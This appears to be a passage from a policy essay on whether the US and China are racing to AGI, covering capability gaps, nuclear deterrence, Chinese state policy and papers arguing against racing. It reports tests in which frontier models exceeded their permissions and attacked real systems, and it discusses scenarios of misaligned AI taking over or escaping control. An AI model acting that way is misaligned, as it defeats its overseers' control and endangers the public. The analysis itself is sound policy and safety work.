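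Some of this disagreement comes from testing models on different tasks. A Chinese model can be nearly as good as an American one at summarising a report but far behind at finding a new kind of software flaw. Researchers who compare public models also usually count from the day of release, but companies have their models for some time before that. OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks several weeks before it released the model. The real gap could be larger than the public one if American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, or smaller if the reverse is true.

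Copying also makes the gap in test scores hard to interpret. If a Chinese company trains its model on an American model's answers, the model may score nearly as well even if the company can't make the next advance itself. People choosing a model to use today can reasonably ignore where its abilities came from, but the source matters for predicting which country will first automate AI research. The gap in computing power may be a better guide to that than the gap in test scores.

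### Is there a finish line?

For one country to have AGI while the other doesn't, there has to be a point at which a country gets it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that there is such a point in their essay *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025). When an atomic bomb went off, everyone could see that it worked, and its effects were immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a comparable moment for AI, because its effects depend on what people build with it and how quickly organisations change the way they work. The dispute over whether Astra is AGI fits their view.

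CNAS also allows that AGI's arrival may be neither sudden nor visible, in which case the phases would blur together and leaders would have trouble knowing which one they were in. That weakens the idea of a finish line, but it doesn't rule out a decisive advantage. A country can fall hopelessly behind without anyone knowing exactly when it happened, as many did in the Industrial Revolution.

Kahl objects that the two countries are competing over several things, and that a lead in one doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. He thinks American companies may keep the best models while Chinese companies sell slightly weaker, cheaper ones around the world and put AI into more robots and factories. He calls this an "asymmetric" form of AI bipolarity. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, includes putting AI to use in national-security agencies and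 in the economy among its five races. Wang, a writer quoted by the Lowy Institute, similarly sees no "shiny medal for first place", but says he doubts only that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

History gives some support to this view. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies than by inventing them first. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century largely because it had more engineers who could put new machinery to use in many industries. Mitre told the Senate that for armed forces, too, adopting a technology matters more than making the breakthrough.

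An advocate of racing could reply that AGI, unlike electricity, could help people adopt it by writing the software, training the staff and redesigning the factory. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that better ideas don't remove conflicts of interest. Even if AGI worked out how to make drone swarms fight brilliantly, a country would still need factories to build them and armed forces that will reorganise around them. This involves thousands of decisions on which people have conflicting interests and private information. Fearon thinks the biggest military prize might therefore go to whoever uses AGI to make its defence industry far more efficient, which depends as much on government and society as on the AI.

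That process could take years, but not necessarily as long as it did with electricity. A government that feared for its survival could overrule many objections, and software updates can be distributed faster than power lines can be built. The slow spread of past technologies is a good reason to doubt that a lead of months would be decisive, but a weaker reason to doubt that a lead of several years would be.

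### Copying and theft

Aschenbrenner himself gives one of the best reasons to think a lead might not last. He expects American companies to have a large advantage in algorithms, but in 2024 he thought their security was so poor that China could easily steal the algorithms. China could also steal the weights of an automated AI researcher, make copies and start its own intelligence explosion. If it was less cautious, it might reach superintelligence first. He also expected China to be able to build power stations for its data centres much faster than the United States, and to make good enough AI chips with its existing machines.

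So his prediction of American dominance depends on much better security. Without it, one successful theft could erase a lead of many months. CNAS seems to think a country that comes second could recover by copying, because it recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

A country that stole an AI model's weights would still need computers to run it. With a tenth of the world's computing power, Chinese companies could run far fewer copies of a stolen AI system that does research than American companies could with 70%, and they would have fewer chips left for its experiments. China would have an equally good AI system but a smaller AI workforce, and the remaining American lead would depend on how much the size of that workforce mattered.

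The follower can also make the leader's advantage less dangerous without closing the gap. If it can ride out a period of weakness, it doesn't have to win the race to avoid domination. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant for a world in which nobody knows who will be ahead.

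### Could AGI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Even a very large technological lead may not help a country dominate a rival that can destroy its cities. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. In the past, it would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. But its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous, and America's thousands of extra warheads haven't made Kim Jong Un give up his own.

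Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one even if it cares less about the result. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can therefore win even if its army is losing. AGI could give one country a much better army without making it care more about Taiwan than China does.

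To escape this, the leader would need to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop nearly all of them in flight. If AGI gave an attacker a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the attempts were independent, the chance of destroying all 100 would be only about 37%. At 99.9% for each launcher, it would be about 90%, which still leaves roughly a one in ten chance that at least one survives. The attacker would also have to trust its estimate of those odds, because it can't rehearse the real attack. Fearon adds that the rival can hide its weapons, use decoys or decide by coin toss where to move its weapons, and no AI can predict a coin toss without the necessary information.

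Missile defence has the same problem. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99%. This was a great success against conventional warheads, but if the missiles had been nuclear, the three or so that got through could each have destroyed a city.

Fearon considers how a rival could respond as AGI's advocates credit it with more and more abilities. If AGI can hack the computers that control nuclear weapons, the rival can disconnect them from outside networks. If it can stop every missile, the rival can smuggle bombs into the leader's territory, much as criminals smuggle drugs, or deliver them by underwater drone. If AGI can detect all the smuggling, too, Fearon answers, "That would really be something." He means that nobody can plan for an opponent with unlimited powers. He also sees little sense in racing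 for "these God-like powers", because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

Other writers take the danger more seriously. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that deterrence could be at risk if one side's AI gets far enough ahead, and notes that military planners have long thought about crippling an enemy's nuclear forces with a first strike. Fearon accepts that AGI could make such a strike more likely to succeed. Many of his countermeasures take time, and a country that doesn't know how vulnerable it is may start too late. If the leading country could also break into its rival's military communications while securing its own, its conventional forces might have a great advantage for a while.

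On balance, Fearon has the better argument about Russia, China and other countries with well-protected nuclear weapons. An attacker would have to disable almost all of the defender's bombs on its first try, because the defender would need only a few to retaliate. Fearon's argument doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons or allies who have them. He also acknowledges that the leading country could take territory that a nuclear rival doesn't consider vital. So AGI could change who wins many wars without letting its owner dictate to Beijing or Washington.

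### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States once had a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb. The monopoly lasted from the first American test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. During those four years, Moscow tightened its control over Eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. By the end of that period, communists were also close to winning the civil war in China. American leaders could not or would not use the bomb to prevent any of this.

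The United States had few bombs in the first years of its nuclear monopoly, and an atomic attack wouldn't have stopped the large Soviet army from marching into Western Europe. Most Americans also didn't want to start another world war. Soviet spies, most famously the physicist Klaus Fuchs, were sending Moscow details of the American bomb design. The monopoly lasted about as long as the most optimistic leads that people now discuss for AGI, and it didn't give the United States dominance.

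The comparison with the American atomic monopoly is imperfect, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* examines how useful it is for thinking about superintelligence. The supply of uranium and plutonium limited how many bombs the Americans could make, whereas the owner of an AGI could run as many copies as its chips allowed. AGI could also do AI research, while the bomb did nothing to speed up physics. The monopoly may also have achieved more than it seems to have, because nobody knows what Stalin would have tried in Western Europe if the Americans had had no bomb.

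Aschenbrenner draws a different lesson from the period after the war, that the United States used its lead in nuclear technology to establish rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and he wants it to do the same with superintelligence. But the main agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature only in 1968, almost 19 years after the US monopoly had ended, and the Soviet Union helped to write it. The two countries could agree because they both had the bomb and neither wanted many others to get it, so the treaty is a poor example of what a country can do with sole control of a weapon.

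### What can the models of 2026 do?

Cyberattacks are the best place to look for a decisive advantage today, because a country can use a new attack almost as soon as its AI finds one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had designed extra safeguards to stop malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, though these could also interrupt legitimate work.

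The rating makes the cyber part of the case for a decisive advantage more believable than it was in 2024. But the company made that judgement itself, and breaking into many well-protected systems is much easier than disabling a country's nuclear forces. To do that, an attacker would have to reach all the important systems at nearly the same time, including those with no outside connection. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated network attacks, which is a good way to see whether they can carry out an attack with many steps. However, a military network also has people who can notice an intruder, disconnect machines or switch to a backup, so success in a simulation would be weaker evidence of success in a war.

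OpenAI was also selling the model. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra its most capable broadly deployed model. If American officials had thought Astra could disarm China, they would have had strong reason to stop the release. Defenders can use the same kind of model to find and repair flaws, although hospitals and water companies may take months to install the repairs.

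A lead grows by itself only if AI speeds up AI research enough. I. J. Good thought there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and eight other economists point out that each advance may be harder to find than the one before. They call progress self-sustaining if it would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power from outside.

By their estimate, this requires each extra point on the Epoch index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reports puts the real figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared. A simplified example shows what the difference means:

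1. Researchers make their algorithms 1% more efficient, which adds about 0.065 points to an AI model's score.
2. If each point makes research 15% more productive, the 0.065 points make it about 1% more productive. Suppose this leads to another 1% improvement in the algorithms. The process can then repeat at full strength.
3. If each point adds only 9%, the next improvement is about 0.6%, the one after that about 0.35%, and so on. All the improvements together come to about 2.4%.

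At 9%, then, AI more than doubles the effect of the original advance, but the boost fades unless people keep adding researchers or chips. A leader in this position gets real help from its AI but doesn't automatically pull further ahead. However, the figure has been rising. METR (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, warns against relying on it, calling the calibration "very loose" and saying that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

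Reports from AI companies show why the figure is so uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a figure of about four times from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. At Anthropic, the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but the company has found no sustained doubling of its research speed. These results are compatible because engineers can write code several times faster and still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

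The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives more direct evidence. Its competitors had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR asked six AI models to improve on a version from March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. People had needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% of extra speed, and most of their ideas had failed too. The March version was already highly optimised, which made the test hard, and newer models may do better.

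AI progress could also accelerate with little military effect. The economists distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI training, from the broad ones that most other work requires. AI that trained better AI every week could still be poor at designing a submarine. The research might also run short of computing power. The economists cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If automated researchers need that many experiments, chips will limit how fast the leader can extend its lead. The same limit would hold back a Chinese laboratory with a stolen copy of the leader's model, and with a seventh of the chips it would run short much sooner.

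## Is China racing for AGI?

On the day the U.S.-China Commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project, commission member Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission's 793-page report contained no evidence for his claim.

Helberg may still have been right about some people in China, since several Chinese companies openly say they want to build AGI. But the national-security case for an American race is much stronger if the Chinese state is racing too, by putting money, chips and orders behind an attempt to build AGI first.

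### What Beijing has published

China's most detailed plan for AI is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, published in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes it as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. Its best-known targets are for adoption. The State Council wants the penetration rate of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials could meet both targets with models well behind the best American ones.

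The initiative's failure to mention AGI or superintelligence, which Transformer points out, doesn't prove that China isn't racing. The White House's AI Action Plan doesn't mention AGI either, though its title begins *Winning the Race*. The texts in which Chinese leaders do mention general AI are more informative.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, told officials to "attach importance to the development of general artificial intelligence" and to guard against the risks. This is probably the closest China's leaders have come in public to adopting AGI as a goal. Beijing's city government published measures to promote AGI the following month.

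The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, goes no further than committing the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious wording as a sign that the government hasn't settled on an approach. The Party's October 2025 recommendations for the plan support that reading because they show how Chinese leaders write when they want a crash programme. They called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields, but general AI was not among them.

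These texts are harder to interpret because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". When the Politburo used it in 2023, it may have meant chatbots that can do many different jobs. But Chinese speakers also use the term for what American companies call AGI. In a draft report on AI governance, Tsinghua University's AI governance institute and Alibaba treat it as another name for "strong AI" and write that AI could change the balance of power between countries.

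Xi Jinping's instructions to the Politburo in April 2025 are ambiguous in a different way. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), he wanted China to use its "new system for mobilizing resources nationwide", which may sound like a Manhattan Project to an American reader. But he also told officials to "prioritize application-oriented development", which suggests he wanted to mobilise the country to use AI.

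China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. A government that thinks this way could spend heavily on AI without caring much which country builds AGI first.

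### Money and chips

Transformer illustrates how little Chinese companies invest in AGI by comparing Zhipu, which has raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, with OpenAI, which has received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. This comparison exaggerates the gap because Zhipu is small. Alibaba, a better comparison, promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is still only about a tenth of the $500 billion that Stargate's backers had announced a month earlier.

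The Chinese government's direct spending seems to be smaller still. A national AI investment fund set up in early 2025 had about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. These figures don't include the cheap electricity and subsidised computing that local governments give companies, but that help would have to be enormous to close the gap.

Low spending doesn't prove a lack of ambition, because American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company, but bans on advanced chips were. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer chips and less capital, Chinese laboratories would be unwise to bet everything on ever-larger models. They might well spend as American companies do if they could.

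The way Chinese officials treated the chips their companies could buy is better evidence. In 2025 they discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the others, would have wanted every H20 Nvidia could make. Beijing seems to have accepted less computing power in the short run to help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers grow. Officials also cited security flaws in the H20, and that concern could be reason enough. But a government in a desperate race would probably have kept the chips away from sensitive networks and used them for training anyway.

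Beijing has also made no concerted move to centralise compute, which Transformer calls a necessary condition for a serious state-led effort. Several large companies, the telecoms operators and local governments each hold part of China's computing power, so a national project would have to take chips from some of them.

The nearest thing to centralisation is "East Data, West Compute", a project that sends computing work from China's crowded eastern cities to western provinces with cheap land and power. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for faster work on this network and on national data pools. A network of distant data centres is well suited to storing data and answering users' questions, but much less suited to training one huge model, which requires chips to exchange data quickly. The network could later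 help the government find and direct spare computing power.

### What the companies and scientists want

The companies' ambitions are much clearer than the government's. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba with Meta among the established companies that aim for superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had already called AGI the company's primary objective. In September 2025 he said that AGI was certain but only a starting point, and that the final goal was a superintelligence that improves itself and surpasses people in every way.

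Wu sells cloud computing, so he has a commercial reason to predict that customers will need a lot of it. Liang had less reason to exaggerate, since his hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early work and he didn't need to impress outside investors. Helberg's claim is roughly true of DeepSeek if it means that talented people in China are trying hard to build AGI and would like to get there first.

A company's goal isn't necessarily its government's, and OpenAI's plan to build AGI doesn't make AGI a US federal programme. The distinction is less clear in China, where the Party can give private companies instructions that are very hard to refuse. If the Chinese government decided to race, it could start with companies that already want to build AGI.

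Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), thinks AGI must be embodied, meaning it has to perceive and act in the physical world. So does Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize.

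Zhu's slogan is "small data, big tasks". A child can learn what a cup is for after seeing a few, without the enormous amount of text that a language model learns from. BIGAI's best-known creation is Tong Tong, a virtual little girl in a simulated home. The program can notice a spill and clean it up without being told to, but it is a long way from automating AI research.

Zhu does want the state to race. In 2023, as a member of a national political advisory body, he urged the government to treat AGI as it had treated "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and its first satellite. China's leaders haven't publicly adopted his proposal. The U.S.-China Commission made a very similar one a year later.

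### The case that China is racing

William Hannas, a former CIA officer, and his colleagues at CSET, the Georgetown think tank, have made the most detailed case that China has a state-backed AGI effort that Americans overlook. They work from Chinese-language sources. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* and *Wuhan's AI Development*, both from 2025, their argument runs roughly like this:

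1. Leading Chinese scientists doubt that language models alone will produce AGI.
2. The state therefore supports several approaches at once, including embodied AI and systems modelled on the brain.
3. In Wuhan, a large industrial city, officials and research institutes are putting AI into factories, commerce and public administration, where it can learn from real-world data.
4. As this AI improves, it could become general, and other Chinese cities could copy the model.

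If Hannas and his colleagues are right, the AI+ Initiative is much weaker evidence against a race, because spreading AI through the economy could be China's way of reaching AGI. Americans who look only for a Chinese version of OpenAI could miss a programme of this kind. The researchers' argument also gives more weight to the U.S.-China Commission's recent concern about the data China is collecting from factories, vehicles and robots.

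But if every factory that adopts AI counts as part of an AGI programme, the theory becomes hard to disprove. City governments also have ordinary reasons to put AI into factories, such as growth and a shrinking workforce. The argument for lasting dominance depends on AI taking over AI research, which happens mostly in software. A system that learns from Wuhan's traffic and assembly lines might be very valuable, but there is no obvious reason why it would be the first to improve itself. Hannas and his colleagues show that parts of the Chinese state support work towards AGI, but they have less evidence that its leaders expect the first country to reach AGI to gain lasting dominance.

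US officials have found evidence that entities linked to China are trying to steal or replicate the most advanced American systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*. The newspaper suggests that China ultimately wants similar capabilities, whatever its diplomats say. It probably does, but that doesn't mean it is trying to get them first. Copying is a cheap way to stay close behind, and it would appeal most to a government that thinks being second is good enough.

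China built its first atomic bomb in secret, so the lack of a public AGI programme is weak evidence that none exists. But a large secret programme would need many chips. If the state took a third of China's AI processors for one, Chinese companies would run short, release new models late and raise cloud prices, and some of their engineers would disappear from public life. Foreign analysts would have a good chance of noticing these changes, even if they didn't know the cause. A small secret laboratory working on new ideas would be much easier to hide.

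Beijing ended its strict Covid policy within weeks in late 2022, after defending it for nearly three years, and it could change its AI policy just as fast. The AI+ Initiative came out before Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed how good AI had become at breaking into computers, so it's a poor guide to what Chinese leaders concluded afterwards.

### What the spy chief wrote

Chen Yixin's September 2026 article came after most of those developments. He published it in a magazine run by China's internet regulator, eleven days before Xi was due in Washington. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* called it Beijing's most detailed account yet of AI's security risks, and the one from the most senior official.

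The Los Angeles Times presented the article as a warning that "runaway AI capabilities could threaten Communist Party control". That makes it sound as though Chen fears an AI that escapes from its operators. His six risks are mostly about what people do with AI:

- hostile forces use fake videos and automated accounts to stir up political conflict
- AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier
- foreign spies use AI to gather secrets, and careless Chinese users leak them
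- countries that lead in AI use export controls and closed models to hold others back
- AI develops faster than laws and public institutions can adapt
- AI changes warfare

The fifth risk comes closest to loss of control. It includes opaque algorithms and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible, according to JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), but Chen is talking about bias, trust and accountability. On cyberattacks, he is worried about American AI that works as intended, and he names Claude Mythos and a cyber version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

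Chen thinks China is in a competition. In Cowhig's translation, he calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". According to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), he saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological independence, foreign threats and rivalry. His remedies, in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), include more research on chips and software, a platform to monitor AI risks, and new laws. He also writes that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will have the initiative on the battlefield. He is describing a military advantage that grows by degrees, and he gives no threshold at which it becomes permanent.

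According to World Journal, Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the New York Times that Beijing treats AI safety as a matter between adversaries and won't give up political security for an international agreement. An American official offered a somewhat different view, telling the Los Angeles Times that the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government about the growing risks. Both could be right, since a government can fear AI and still distrust the country that asks it to slow down.

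Other Chinese statements from 2026 do address AI escaping human control. On 17 July Xi told the World AI Conference that people must ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). He compared AI to a swift horse that should run both fast and steadily. Kyle Chan, who follows China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the Los Angeles Times that loss of control was appearing more often in official speeches and documents, and that Chinese officials were watching the Hugging Face attack closely.

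In October, a researcher at a state institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, described tests in which some frontier models exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems. She writes in *AI越界警示* (Xinhua, 2026) that this behavior doesn't prove AI is generally out of control. She recommends isolating networks, giving AI agents as few permissions as possible, and having highly autonomous models independently tested before release.

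A government worried about losing control of AI has some reason not to race. Daniel Remler of CNAS doubts that this worry will lead to an agreement, especially while Beijing thinks it is behind. China would gain from persuading the Americans to slow down, so some of its public concern may be tactical. The safety tests are harder to explain that way, since China could make speeches without doing them.

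### Is the race a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a US-China race to superintelligence comes largely from people and organisations associated with the United States. He calls the story dangerous because it could be self-fulfilling.

In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he considers it "plausible" that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he calls it a fiction that both countries are already racing for such a decisive advantage.

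His account of where the story came from is convincing, since the story reached Washington mainly through American think tanks, foundations and company heads. Nobody has produced good public evidence for the Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" that Sam Altman reportedly described to intelligence officials in 2017.

The evidence about China's intentions is more mixed, but it mostly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the state. Beijing has included a cautious line on general AI in a five-year plan, left computing power divided among competing companies and turned away useful chips. But "fiction" is too strong a word for the companies' ambitions, since DeepSeek and Alibaba say they want AGI, much as OpenAI does. It also doesn't fit Zhu, who proposed a national crash programme without prompting from Washington. Chinese leaders also describe a race in which countries compete for chips, industries and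 influence, though it has no single end point.

Other researchers have since agreed with him. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". But some of this agreement comes from a small group of people who cite one another. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, which is also the basis for the Transformer article and shares an author with it. Beijing's treatment of the H20 is therefore especially useful evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of Chinese speeches.

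### What would show a state-led race?

A state-led race would need one organisation with authority, a great deal of computing power and a reason to hurry. Some signs would be much more telling than others:

| Observation | Innocent explanation | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Party leaders give one body a budget and a deadline for AGI | Hard to find one | None; the five-year plan only explores paths |
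| The state takes chips from several companies for one training project | A military emergency | None |
| Officials press companies to buy every foreign chip they can | Strong commercial demand | The reverse, in the case of the H20 |
| Leading laboratories all stop publishing their models | Protection of trade secrets | Chinese open-weight models are still spreading abroad |
| Chinese groups copy or steal American models | A cheap way to stay close behind | Yes, according to US officials |

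The second would be the hardest to explain away, because companies such as Alibaba would lose customers and revenue. American agencies could look for it by tracking chip purchases, new power lines and unexplained shortages at Chinese cloud companies. The fourth would be the easiest to see, since anyone can check whether DeepSeek has published its latest model. If one company stopped publishing its models, it might only want to make more money, but if most stopped within a few weeks, the most likely reason would be a government order.

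## Does racing for AGI make the United States less safe?

China's government doesn't seem to be racing for AGI yet, and an American race could give it a reason to start. Several researchers argue that racing could leave the United States worse off in other ways, even if it reached AGI first. They accept much of what advocates of racing believe about AGI's power, but argue that those beliefs are good reasons not to race.

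### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, write about superintelligence rather than AGI, because a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, whoever built it first. They take two assumptions from the case for racing:

1. The first country with superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons.
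2. Governments are rational, put survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.

There is little reason to race unless both assumptions are true. Even then, Katzke and Futerman argue, a country that races has to get past three dangers in turn.

The first risk is war, because a rival that expects to be at America's mercy has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. It might hit data centres or chip factories with a cyberattack or conventional missiles, betting that Washington wouldn't start a nuclear war over a limited strike. Katzke and Futerman see three ways such an attack might be avoided, none of them attractive. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The United States might keep its project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Or the rival might think it could win, which means the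 race is so close that nobody has time to be careful. Spying doesn't solve the problem. If the rival can steal the American model, the United States gains little by building it first, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

A country that avoids war could still lose control of the AI it builds. To beat every other army and AI system, a superintelligence would probably have to improve very quickly, before anyone could copy it. The faster it improves, the less time there is to work out how to control it. If control were lost, a system that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could presumably defeat the American ones too.

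The last danger is that power becomes concentrated at home. The company, project head or security officials who controlled the system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the public as the country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would need principles that let it refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should, and that a secret crash programme would leave no time for the public to debate those principles. An international project could concentrate power too, so this danger is more an argument against secrecy and haste than against an American project.

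Katzke and Futerman conclude that the probability of loss of control is "high", but they take no position on how likely it is and show only that it is more likely if superintelligence arrives suddenly. That weakens their argument, because the probability could still be low even if a sudden arrival doubled it.

The other weakness is that a government needs much less confidence to race than to start a war. A president who gave superintelligence a 20% chance of being decisive might well spend $100 billion on getting it first, but a Chinese leader with the same belief would be reckless to bomb a nuclear power's data centres. So the assumptions behind a race lead to war only if the rival is very confident in them, or becomes so as the American project nears completion.

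### Two later papers

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute four assumptions to advocates of racing: AGI is feasible soon, it gives its controller a decisive strategic advantage, national security depends on who gets that advantage, and someone else is racing or probably will. They accept all four at first, and argue as follows:

1. A country that races gives up some safety for speed.
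2. AI could cause a catastrophe in at least five ways. AI with the wrong goals could take over, people could use obedient AI to seize power, or a rival could start a preventive war. A series of smaller shocks could bring institutions down, or people could gradually hand over control to AI systems that each do as they are told.
3. Technical research on making AI obedient addresses only the takeover by AI with the wrong goals. The rest also require laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time.
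4. So racing raises several risks at once, and winning doesn't remove them.

They question two of the assumptions only afterward. They doubt that a slight lead would be decisive, and they deny that a rival is certain to race regardless of what the United States does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reply to a common argument for speed, that safety researchers need powerful models to study. Much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and a test is of little use if competition forces the company to release the model anyway. If companies replace their models twice as fast, researchers also get half as long with each one. Twice as many researchers, or AI assistants, might do the same work in half the time, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to draw workers away from safety.

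The same two researchers wrote the October 2026 paper on the "triple risk" with Matthew Rendall, so its agreement with their earlier work isn't independent support. The new paper adds the risk that the United States starts a race and loses it, and expresses more doubt about preventive war.

| Paper | Main dangers | Preventive war | Preferred alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | War, loss of control, concentrated power at home | A rational response to a rival's project | A verified agreement not to build superintelligence |
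| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Five kinds of catastrophe, and less useful safety research | One danger among several | Cooperation, perhaps with deterrence |
| Rendall and colleagues | Being overtaken, war, loss of control | Doubtful, but possible | Safety research, shared with rivals |

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman assume that governments understand superintelligence. One reason for Rendall and colleagues' doubts is that they think most policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction until they see it. That would make war less likely, because governments wouldn't bomb a data centre over a threat they didn't believe in. It would also make loss of control more likely, because the same officials wouldn't insist on precautions.

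### When is it rational to hold back?

A simple game shows how much the answer depends on how dangerous racing is. The United States and China each choose whether to hold back or race. Higher numbers mean better outcomes. First, suppose racing is perfectly safe.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 3, China 3 | US 1, China 4 |
| **US races** | US 4, China 1 | US 2, China 2 |

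Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think advocates of racing see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. By racing, the United States gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they'd each get if both held back.

Now suppose that any race, even by one country alone, has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that leaves both countries with a payoff of 0. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 4(1 − p), and the payoff when both race falls from 2 to 2(1 − p). A country that holds back while the other races gets 1 − p, since the catastrophe would hit it too.

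If both countries are holding back, neither gains by starting to race as long as 3 ≥ 4(1 − p), or p ≥ 0.25. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is mutual racing. If China is racing, the United States gets 2(1 − p) by racing and half as much by holding back. That remains true even if p is 0.9, because stopping alone doesn't remove the danger in this game.

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Each country wants to hold back if the other does and race if the other does, so its choice depends on what it expects. Let q be the probability, in Washington's view, that China will hold back. Then:

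- holding back is worth 3q + (1 − p)(1 − q)
- racing is worth 4(1 − p)q + 2(1 − p)(1 − q)

Holding back is at least as good when q is at least (1 − p)/3p.

| Chance of catastrophe (p) | How sure Washington must be that China will hold back |
|---|---|
| 20% | No amount of certainty is enough |
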